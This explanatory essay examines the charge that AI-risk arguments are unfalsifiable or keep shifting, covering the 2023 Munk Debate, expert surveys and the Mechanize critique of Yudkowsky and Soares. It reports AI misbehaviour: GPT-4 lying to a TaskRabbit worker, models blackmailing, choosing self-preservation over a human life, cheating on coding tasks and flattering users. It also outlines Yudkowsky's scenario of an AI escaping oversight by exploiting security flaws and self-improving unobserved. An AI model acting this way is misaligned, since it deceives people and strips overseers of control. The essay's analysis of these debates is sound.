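# The charge that AI-risk arguments are unfalsifiable and keep changing

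## The 2023 Munk Debate and what the charge means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Researchers who take this possibility seriously are mostly concerned with future systems, above all superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of their critics' objections concern the form of the argument more than its content. Some critics say that nobody can test it, or that no conceivable evidence would count against it. Others say that its supporters produce a new version whenever someone refutes the old one. People make the same charge against astrology and conspiracy theories, and if it is right about AI risk, there is little point in going through the arguments one by one.

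The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, the best-known sceptics in this dispute, argued their case at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. LeCun said that nobody can disprove the catastrophe scenarios, and Mitchell said that nobody has evidence for them. Neither made the whole charge there, and the full accusation that AI-risk arguments are revised after the fact comes from later critics.

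### The exchange in Toronto

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series of public debates on major political and scientific questions. The debate on 22 June 2023, held before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall, was on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the speakers' jobs at the time. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Tegmark was a professor at MIT working on AI and physics. LeCun was vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, and Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute.

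Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton, so listeners could not settle the debate by deferring to the more eminent researcher. Tegmark was also a campaigner: according to Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he was president of the Future of Life Institute and, with Elon Musk, had led that year's open letter calling for a moratorium on large language models.

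Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. Rudyard Griffiths, the chair of the series, moderated. This outline comes from *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by a supporter of Bengio and Tegmark who calls himself heavily biased.

Tegmark spoke first and named three routes to disaster. He had described the same three to Griffiths in an interview before the debate, which The Hub (2023) published:

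- **Rogue AI.** A system relentlessly pursues a goal that does not match human goals. The usual word for such a mismatch, between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend, is misalignment. Tegmark's comparison was with people who cut down a rainforest for money and wipe out the species living in it as a by-product.
- **Malicious use.** The AI obeys its owner perfectly, and the owner wants to kill as many people as possible. Tegmark pointed to mass shooters in the United States.
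- **Humans outcompeted.** Companies that keep human workers and managers lose to companies that replace them with AI, and the same happens to armies and governments. Nobody attacks anyone, yet at the end, Tegmark said, "it's not our future anymore because we lost control".

LeCun answered that making AI safe is a hard but solvable engineering problem. Bengio saw no scientific reason why machines could not match human intelligence, perhaps within years, and said no argument for staying calm had yet convinced him. Mitchell complained that the fear of extinction rests on speculation rather than evidence, and compared calls to halt AI with calls to halt vaccines because of unfounded worries. She also argued that a truly intelligent machine would have the common sense not to misread its instructions.

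In their rebuttals, the speakers disagreed about proof. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-written summary of the recording, Tegmark spoke first again. He said that anyone who claims AI is no threat is the one making the extraordinary claim, and should produce extraordinary evidence. LeCun replied that the extinction scenarios sound like film plots. He said nobody can disprove them, but the risk is negligible because engineers will build these systems gradually and check each stage before going further. Bengio then responded to a comparison with a teapot in space, saying that nobody has evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, whereas everyone can see AI systems getting more intelligent.

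The teapot comes from a 1952 essay by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, "Is There a God?". Suppose someone claims that a china teapot is orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, and that it is too small for the best telescopes to detect. Nobody can prove this person wrong, but Russell thought it would be absurd to treat that as a reason for belief. The burden of proof is on whoever claims the teapot exists, not on those who doubt it.

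Bengio's reply answers this comparison only in part. Visible progress in AI is evidence that machines may come to outdo people, but the rogue-AI scenario also requires that such machines would pursue harmful ends and that people would fail to stop them, and progress is not yet evidence of either. The reply is stronger on malicious use, since nobody doubts that murderous people exist. The open question there is whether defenders with AI can keep up with attackers. LeCun had told Griffiths that they can, because they are more numerous and better funded.

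Tegmark's demand also has a weakness, because nobody can show that AI will never cause a catastrophe, just as nobody could search the whole solar system for Russell's teapot. In the open discussion, though, the side for the resolution compared AI with new medicines, which companies may not sell until they have shown them to be safe. That comparison is about whether to permit something, whereas Russell's teapot is about whether to believe something. A regulator can reasonably refuse a drug that has no proven dangers, even if a scientist reasonably declines to believe the drug is dangerous without evidence. Much of the quarrel over who bears the burden of proof comes from confusing these two questions.

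The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate and wrote the next day that none of the four debaters had convinced him in either direction. He had firmly opposed the resolution beforehand and still did afterward. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, he attributed the disagreement between Bengio and Mitchell to Bengio's pessimism and Mitchell's optimism, with no solid evidence available to resolve it.

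### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands and called the result a draw for the time being, and the organisers emailed ballots to ticket-holders. The video of the debate closes with a result of 61% to 39%. According to a comment under von Wendt's post, the organisers later corrected this to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

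A three-point shift is weak evidence. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people returned their ballots. Even a random sample of 500 would have had a margin of error of about four points either way, and this sample was not random, because people who answer an email after a debate probably differ from those who don't. Munk Debates (2023) also stated that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net movement. The result would be the same if 10 percent had moved to the sceptics' side and 7 percent had moved the other way.

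LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules of the series, which reward the side that gains support, though nearly two-thirds of those who answered still sided with their opponents. Neither fact bears on whether AI is dangerous, since even a flawless count would have measured only persuasion in one room on one evening.

The resolution was also loose enough for people to agree on the facts and vote differently. Byrnes (2023) pointed out in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* that it set no time frame. It also didn't specify how large a risk has to be to count as a threat. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, another LessWrong commentary, Tegmark said that his side was only arguing for a risk above zero, and LeCun called the risk negligible. A risk of one in a hundred million would fit both descriptions.

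Von Wendt understood Tegmark to put the risk above 10%, and LeCun to put it at the same level as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark gave as one in a hundred million. If both figures cover the same period, they differ by a factor of at least ten million. Von Wendt also credited Bengio with an estimate of 10% to 50%, but Bengio replied in the comments that this range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not for catastrophe, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

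### What "existential" covers

Griffiths told the audience the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. An event that killed 1% of humanity would be horrific but would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. A world in which everyone lives comfortably but machines permanently make every decision might qualify, so Tegmark's scenario in which humans are outcompeted belongs on the list.

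The breadth of the definition makes the claim harder to test. Extinction is a definite event, but nobody could confirm on a given date that a loss of potential was permanent, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards. Critics who call the claim slippery have a point here, although the same difficulty affects any claim about permanence, including the claim that a language has died out for ever.

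### Three complaints under one name

"Unfalsifiable" is the word critics use most often, and they use it for at least three different faults. There may be no possible observation that could count against a claim. The claim may be testable in principle, but not with current systems and methods. Or its supporters may rewrite it after each challenge. These faults call for different evidence, and an argument can have one without the others.

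The strict meaning of "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. His favourite example was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Astronomers measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse, and a clearly different figure from the one predicted would have counted against the theory. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, whose followers could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. Popper said that unfalsifiable claims are not science as they stand, though some may become science later. He did not say that they are false or meaningless.

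The claim "AI will one day cause a catastrophe" fails this standard because any number of years without a catastrophe is compatible with it. "AI will cause human extinction by 2035" meets the standard, since it will be refuted if people are alive in 2036. Most people who worry about AI instead give a probability, which is hard to test for an event that can happen only once. If someone puts the risk at 10% and nothing happens, that is the outcome they thought most likely. LeCun's claim that the risk is "negligible" is similarly hard to test. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against it, but would come too late to be useful. Because the final outcome is a poor test of either view, any useful test has to come from the steps that lead up to it.

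Calling a claim *untestable for now* is a much milder complaint. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. The prediction was falsifiable in principle throughout that century, even though testing it was out of reach in practice. Russell's teapot is also untestable only for now, since a good enough survey of the right stretch of space would find it or rule it out. A claim can lack evidence even if it is easy to test, and belief in the teapot is silly because nobody has any reason to expect one there. The teapot is therefore closer to Mitchell's complaint about missing evidence than to Popper's criterion.

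The difference shows in an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public figures' arguments about AI risk, sets out his argument as numbered premises. Developers train current AI systems on computers connected to the internet. An AI that understands its surroundings and can find security flaws could escape from those computers by itself. A sufficiently intelligent one would rather exploit a flaw than ask a human to copy it, because asking is slow and might raise the alarm. Once on less closely watched computers, it could improve itself unobserved until it was able to kill everyone.

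The same study records the opposite view from the investor Marc Andreessen, that such arguments have no testable or falsifiable content. He is wrong about the chain as a whole. Anyone can check whether the training computers have an internet connection, and researchers can measure how well a model finds security flaws. They can also put a model in a sealed environment and see whether it breaks out or asks. But nobody can safely test the last premise, and the conclusion about extinction depends on it. Andreessen's complaint has some force against that premise and very little against the earlier ones.

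LeCun's confidence also rests on something that can't yet be tested. He told Griffiths that he had a potential design for safe AI, but that nobody had built it yet, and added, "So we don't know if it works." He also bet that today's kind of language model would disappear within five years, which people can check when the five years are up.

The third complaint is that the argument is a *moving target*, meaning that its content changes when someone challenges it while its conclusion and its supporters' stated confidence stay the same. Someone who drops a refuted premise and becomes less sure of the conclusion is responding reasonably, so a change in content alone doesn't fit the definition. Even an unchanged conclusion proves little, because scientists regularly revise theories under pressure and are often right to.

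Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, proposed in a 1970 essay that a revision to a theory is sound if the new version predicts facts that the old one did not and observation then confirms some of them. A revision that accommodates a failed prediction without predicting anything new is *ad hoc*.

The standard examples come from astronomy. In the 1840s Uranus was departing from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, predicting a planet named Vulcan. That revision could also be proved wrong, but nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. If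 Le Verrier's followers had answered that Vulcan was there but impossible to see, their revision would have been ad hoc and very like Russell's teapot.

The test applies to AI with little change. Suppose someone warns that advanced AI will be dangerous because it will misunderstand what people want, and then AI systems turn out to understand people well. The same person then says that the danger lies in systems that understand perfectly and do not care. This new version is ad hoc if it has no implications that anyone could check. But if it implies that systems able to describe their users' wishes correctly will sometimes knowingly act against them, it makes a new prediction that could be false, and experiments can show whether the revision was worth making. A critic who says that the argument has changed also needs dated texts showing what its supporters said before and after the challenge,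 since the later version may not be new.

Taken literally, the charges that an argument is unfalsifiable and that the same argument keeps changing are hard to reconcile. A claim that nothing could refute would never need revising, so every forced revision is a sign that some fact or objection counted against it.

Lakatos's account allows a consistent version of the charge. He described a research programme as a hard core that its members agree not to give up, surrounded by a belt of supporting assumptions that they adjust to fit new evidence. A critic can say that "AI may well destroy humanity" is the core and that the particular stories about how it would happen are the belt. The stories are then falsifiable, and some may have failed, but people keep the conclusion regardless. This accusation is damaging if true, but it concerns how people have behaved, so neither Popper's criterion nor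 the teapot can establish it. Lakatos also thought that every successful science, including Newton's, protects a core in this way. The critic therefore still has to show that the adjustments to the belt predicted nothing new, or that what they predicted did not come true.

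## The sceptics' case: LeCun, Mitchell and later critics

In 2023 and 2024, LeCun mainly complained that people were arguing about the safety of a machine nobody yet knew how to build. Mitchell complained that the evidence for alarm tended to be weaker than claimed when she looked it up. In November 2025, three people who run an AI company made the full accusation that believers in AI risk protect their theory from evidence.

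### LeCun's engineering argument

LeCun told The Hub that asking for safe human-level AI now is "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". Frank Whittle filed his patent for a turbojet in January of that year, and his first engine did not run until 1937. On Twitter in the spring of 2023, LeCun compared discussions of AI safety with discussions of airliner safety in 1890, thirteen years before the Wright brothers flew.

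LeCun thinks the risk from AI is untestable for now, which is a reasonable view. He thinks AI is where jet engines were in 1890, when nobody could have studied the details that determine whether an engine is safe, such as how hot it runs and how its metal ages. Someone then might have guessed correctly that airliners would crash, but could not have said how often or what to do about it.

LeCun said in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, that "we don't even have a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet". If nobody can judge a machine before someone designs it, nobody can call it safe either, and the right estimate of the risk is "unknown". Yet a week before the Munk Debate, Taylor (2023) quoted him in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* calling an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". The missing design can't justify that much confidence, so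 his confidence must come from his views on how engineers will build these systems and what goals the systems will have.

LeCun also set aside the systems that already existed, because he thought their errors would accumulate. ChatGPT and similar systems are autoregressive language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, the probability that an answer of *n* pieces is correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 pieces will be right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 pieces about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that reliable systems would need a different design. His formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, so it fails for a model that can notice and correct its mistakes.

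LeCun also told The Hub that today's models are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so even if scaled up to human level, which he doubted was possible. He wants to replace them with systems that search for the output that best satisfies a set of objectives, including guardrails such as obeying humans. His optimism is therefore about a kind of AI that the industry had not adopted. If companies reach human-level AI with language models instead, his own reasoning gives cause for worry.

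LeCun expects progress to be gradual. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said engineers will first build something about as clever as a cat or a parrot and then work upwards, adding guardrails as they go and correcting those that turn out wrong. He called it ridiculous to think that one slight mistake would kill everyone. If somebody's AI goes rogue, he expects other people's AI to police it.

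If safe AI proves impossible, LeCun thinks nobody will build the unsafe kind. His precedents are nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets, both abandoned as too dangerous. On Twitter in 2023 he wrote that until someone has a halfway credible design, "we are discussing the sex of angels", and that the worst possible outcome is that nobody deploys the technology. Mowshowitz (2023) collected LeCun's posts from that period in *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* and called his position obvious nonsense. A more careful commenter there pointed out that "we will see the danger and stop" is a different claim from "there is no danger". A company will stop in time only if somebody is measuring the danger and the company is willing to give up the product.

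TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer about jets, saying that the trial and error behind safe aviation killed thousands of passengers. After each crash, people were still around to study the wreckage. His comparison therefore works for AI failures that are visible and limited, but defenders of the risk argument doubt that the important failure will be either. Still, LeCun has made predictions that people can check before any catastrophe. He expects AI's abilities to grow without sudden jumps and companies to shelve systems they can't make safe.

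LeCun's remaining argument is that people wrongly assume an intelligent machine will want to take over. Humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves compete for status because evolution made them social animals with hierarchies. He told Fridman that orangutans are nearly as clever as humans but have no such drive, because they live mostly alone. He concludes that a desire to dominate has to be "hardwired", and that engineers have every reason to leave it out.

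LeCun's orangutan example is weaker than it sounds, since adult male orangutans do threaten and fight their rivals. But he needs only the general point that a creature can be intelligent without being ambitious, and he is surely right about that. Bengio, however, had not relied on a drive to dominate. He told The Hub that survival is useful for almost any goal, and that a system trying to survive has a reason to control its surroundings. A machine could seek power for this reason without wanting status, and the orangutan example gives no evidence about how likely that is.

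### Mitchell's fact-checks

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-4, had got a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The human, a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it wasn't, and that it had a vision impairment. News reports told this as the story of an AI that hired a person and lied to them.

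Mitchell looked into the test for her newsletter and told The Hub that "it turns out that's not at all what happened". GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web. A human tester brought up TaskRabbit and typed everything in.

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, published a record of the session that supports much of what she said. The tester suggested TaskRabbit, later reminded the model that a human could solve the puzzle, and prompted it to reason out loud. The model did write the job advertisement, which offered $20 for less than an hour's work setting up an account with a paid CAPTCHA-solving service.

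This check undermines the claim that GPT-4 hired someone by itself, but supports the claim that it lied. Nobody told the model to deceive the worker, and it made up the vision impairment when a truthful answer would have got in the way of its task. Mitchell's "not at all" is therefore too strong. The test is some evidence that a language model will lie when lying is useful, but no evidence that a model in early 2023 could carry out a plan without help, and Yudkowsky's escape scenario requires both.

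Mitchell also checked a statistic that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors cited in the *New York Times* in March 2023. They wrote that more than 700 AI experts had answered a survey, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Mitchell looked at the survey and was not convinced.

The organisation AI Impacts had run that survey in 2022, and 738 researchers took part, about 17% of those invited. Each participant saw only some of the questions, and 162 answered the one about humans losing control of AI. Their median answer was 10%, so "half of AI researchers" meant roughly 81 people. Even a perfectly random sample of 162 would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

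A broader question in the same survey gave the claim better support. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that nearly half of the 559 people who answered it gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example.

AI Impacts repeated the exercise in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported these results:

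| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 149 | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 162 | 661 | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | 655 | 41% |

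The larger survey deals with Mitchell's complaint about numbers. "Between two-fifths and a half" is a fair summary of what respondents said, though "half of AI researchers" is at the top of the range. The survey can also be used to check LeCun's claim, in a post reproduced in Muffett's *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*, that scientists who agree with the "doomers" are "an infinitesimal minority in the AI community". He may be close to right if agreeing means thinking that AI will probably kill everyone, since the median answers were only 5% or 10%, but he is wrong by a wide margin if it means thinking the risk is serious.

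The percentages may not be reliable as forecasts. Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction by AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general. Yet 51% of respondents gave the narrower event at least a 10% chance, while 47% gave the broader one that chance. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap that small could be chance.

When the researchers asked about timing, one group estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task, and gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is very nearly the same event, and gave a 50% chance by 2116. Random variation can't explain the 69-year gap. The answers depended on the wording, so the respondents were not reporting a settled forecast.

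Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking for a probability of extinction already promotes the idea, and pointed to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers answered that four differently worded questions produced similar results, and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. These replies address careless wording and dropouts, but not the people who never opened the invitation. Grace and colleagues did find, however, that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

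Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. They cite a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts in the study said 3%. Some well-known researchers have given much higher estimates. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade.

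The survey therefore refutes the idea that only a fringe is worried, but it is very weak evidence that the worry is correct. Mitchell's underlying complaint, that people were treating opinion as evidence, still applies despite the larger sample.

### Superintelligence without common sense

Mitchell also argued that some of the best-known disaster stories contradict themselves. In a 2019 *New York Times* essay, she took an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels, and it decides the best way is to get rid of the human population.

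Mitchell objects that the story requires a machine that understands people superbly when fighting them but barely understands what they ask for. To lower carbon dioxide by killing everyone, the machine would have to outwit billions of people who want to live, so it would need to know what they fear, whom they trust and how they would react. A machine that knew all this would also know that the people who asked for less carbon dioxide did not want to die.

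This is a good argument against stories that depend on a misunderstanding, though whether the danger was ever supposed to lie in misunderstanding is now disputed. The argument doesn't address a machine that understands the request perfectly and pursues something else. To rule out that machine, Mitchell needs a stronger premise, and she defended one in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Mitchell replied that nothing known about human minds suggests that pure reasoning can be separated from the emotions and culture that shape people's goals.

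That may be true of humans without being true of machines, which companies train in a completely different way. It also fits poorly with LeCun's orangutan example, because LeCun argues that intelligence can exist without human drives and Mitchell doubts that it can. The two can both be sceptics without sharing a theory, but a listener can't rely fully on both arguments.

Most researchers in the 2023 survey did not share her view of Russell's concern. After reading his warning that an advanced system may do exactly what people ask for but not what they want, 54% rated the problem as very important or among the most important in the field.

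In her interview with The Hub, Mitchell conceded that bad actors using AI were the one plausible route to an existential threat. But she didn't believe that one either, because she thought many layers of institutions and technology protect societies from a sudden shock.

### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI to do people's jobs. They wrote an essay arguing against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They have an obvious interest in the book being wrong, because if it is right, companies like theirs are helping to cause human extinction. Their essay opens by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world.

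Barnett had already made the central complaint in 2024, when he replied to a statement of MIRI's communication strategy by saying that its researchers rarely predict anything new about the years before the catastrophe. He argued that someone who understands AI well enough to be confident of extinction should also be able to predict what will happen before it, just as an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, which Barnett called a cop-out. Barnett did not dismiss the danger altogether, but he put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, whereas he believed several people at MIRI put it above 80%.

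Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu developed this complaint into a full argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They summarise the book as arguing that current training methods produce AI with preferences very unlike human ones, and that such AI, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They ask for a theory of how training shapes AI, and they want that theory to have passed some test on existing systems. A theory that predicts only what future superintelligence will do is, in their words, "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence first.

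Barnett and his co-authors next criticise how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Millions of people use AI every day, and the models are mostly friendly. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence, because companies train models to sound friendly whatever is going on inside them. Barnett and his co-authors answer with the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague could have many motives, including a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without some specific sign of one.

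The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a model with hidden hostile goals would get through a month of ordinary use without incident 95% of the time, and a harmless model 99% of the time. The ratio is 0.96, so a quiet month should hardly change anyone's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably discount a model's friendly behaviour as evidence if training would produce it whether or not the model had hostile goals.

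But the same is true of the cookies, since poisoners and kind colleagues both bring them. People eat them because they already know that poisoners are rare. Nobody knows whether hostile goals are similarly rare among superintelligent machines, so the cookie example assumes an answer to the question the two sides are arguing about. It does show that a machine's behaviour being compatible with hostile goals is no reason to believe it has them.

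Bad behaviour is where the essay is at its most forceful. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident as support for what they call "alien drives":

- Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, resorting to blackmail and scheming in tests
- several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario Anthropic had constructed
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks
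- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praising Hitler
- ChatGPT flattering its users excessively after an update
- chatbots drawing users into delusion and suicide

Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was himself a person. They conclude that the examples support a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives, and add that such incidents are rare.

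If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour for their theory and never count good behaviour against it, they are breaking a rule of probability. When a result would support a theory, its absence has to count against the theory at least a little. Suppose someone is 50% confident in alien drives and thinks a certain test has a 60% chance of producing blackmail if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Seeing blackmail should raise their confidence to 67%, and seeing none should lower it to 36%. The charge is fair wherever believers treated bad results as support without saying beforehand how much a good result would lower their confidence.

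The "human drives" theory has the same weakness. Humans have done almost everything, so almost any misconduct by a machine will resemble something a human once did. Barnett and his co-authors accept that models behave in alien ways when given strange inputs designed to make them fail, but set those cases aside because they see no reason to expect superintelligent AI to face such inputs. That may be right, but they are explaining away the observations that best fit the rival theory, which is what they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing. A human-like AI could also still be dangerous, for example if it resorted to blackmail.

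The book relies heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures that love ice cream. The essay replies that evolution could act only on the genome, about three billion letters of DNA, and could not directly adjust what a person learns over a lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI, adjusts every connection in the network. The essay argues that a better comparison is a child who grows up where everyone regards lending at interest as wrong and predictably comes to agree. This is also an argument from analogy, but it implies that what a model ends up caring about should follow closely from its training, which experiments can check.

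Like LeCun, Barnett and his co-authors expect problems to show up in time to fix them. The book says that engineers get one try, because no test on a weak system can settle how a system strong enough to kill everyone will behave. Barnett and his co-authors answer that many systems would fall between those extremes. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in that range, where people can learn from its failures. They cite OpenAI's models, which became more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released models and patched whatever went wrong.

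The criticism closest to the charge of changing arguments concerns Yudkowsky and Soares's past writing. They were writing about AI long before language models, and according to the essay they foresaw neither these models nor how easily companies would make them friendly. When the models arrived, the two said their theory had been compatible with them all along. The essay leaves open whether they reinterpreted their old claims or had made claims too vague to be proved wrong, because "the result is the same".

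Reinterpreting a clear claim that failed is different from having made a claim that was always too vague to test. Only the old texts can show which happened, and the essay quotes none from before the book. It also says that the theory "would most naturally predict" models plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing this. If the theory does predict that, it is falsifiable, and the complaint should be that the evidence so far goes against it.

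## How defenders of AI-risk arguments reply

Defenders of the risk arguments have several replies, which work well against anyone who says that an unfalsifiable claim deserves no attention, but less well against Barnett's complaint that some people are far more confident of extinction than the evidence justifies.

### Untestable claims can be true

Cosmologists expect that in about 100 billion years, the expansion of space will have carried every galaxy outside our local group out of sight, and the local group will have merged into a single galaxy. Astronomers living then would see only that galaxy, surrounded by darkness. Billions of others would still exist, but the astronomers would have no way to check this.

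People can also be too quick to call a claim untestable. A community that had always lived in an underground bunker would find "things fall down" simpler than Newton's theory that all masses attract each other, and nothing in daily life would distinguish the two. The community would have the means to test Newton's theory, and would lack only the idea for an experiment like Henry Cavendish's. In the 1790s, he hung a rod with small lead balls at its ends from a wire and measured how strongly larger balls attracted them.

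Critics can grant all this and still object to the confidence. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but objected to people who put the chance of extinction above 80%. For someone who starts at 5%, reaching 80% means moving from odds of 1:19 to 4:1, which takes evidence 76 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. If nobody can test the theory, nobody has evidence like that, and the increase has to rest on argument alone.

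Some defenders think reasoning can support claims about AI risk without direct observations. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues wrote that many of the arguments have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable. If a person can already think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a future model might find it too, even if today's models can't. Other defenders point out that mathematicians learn new things without observing anything.

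Mathematicians can check each other's proofs line by line, but the premises about AI concern what training does to a network and how people will respond, which reasoning alone can't settle. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls their case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". That is harsh, since a thought experiment can show that a model could deceive its trainers. But a figure like 80% depends on how likely a model is to do so, which a thought experiment can't establish.

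### Predicting the end but not the path

When critics demand earlier predictions, Yudkowsky replies that an endpoint can be easier to foresee than the path to it. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two examples from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nobody knows a lottery's winning numbers in advance, but someone who buys a single ticket will almost certainly lose. An ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can track its molecules. According to *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't know when the world will end, but they think that what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence soon can be "an easy call".

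Other defenders mention the climate, which scientists can forecast for 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute is a clearer example, because nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is one in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion.

The principle is sound, but in all these cases people have either watched the process run to its end many times or tested the laws behind it. Physicists have timed the decay of countless atoms. Scientists have compared climate models from the 1970s onwards with decades of measured warming, and most of the models did well. Climate scientists also give figures for 2040 and 2070, and few people would trust one who gave a figure only for 2100. A theory doesn't have to predict everything along the way, but one held with confidence should predict something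 its rivals don't.

Flight is a better precedent for the defenders. Leonardo da Vinci thought that people could fly because birds do, four centuries before anyone built a working aeroplane. His flapping designs were wrong and he had no record of successful forecasts, but he was right that people could fly. Similar reasoning supports the view that machines can surpass human intelligence, because brains are physical things and nothing suggests that they are the best possible. But Leonardo's argument was only about what is possible, so he could not have used it to predict when people would fly or how many would die in crashes.

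MIRI often compares advanced AI to Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human even though no human can predict its moves. Barnett replied that this assumes two players, one of whom has to lose. Humanity may not act as a single player, and the AIs may not either. An AI may not aim to win, or may "win" by becoming richer than people without killing anyone. The rules of chess settle all these points in advance, but for AI they are most of what the two sides disagree about.

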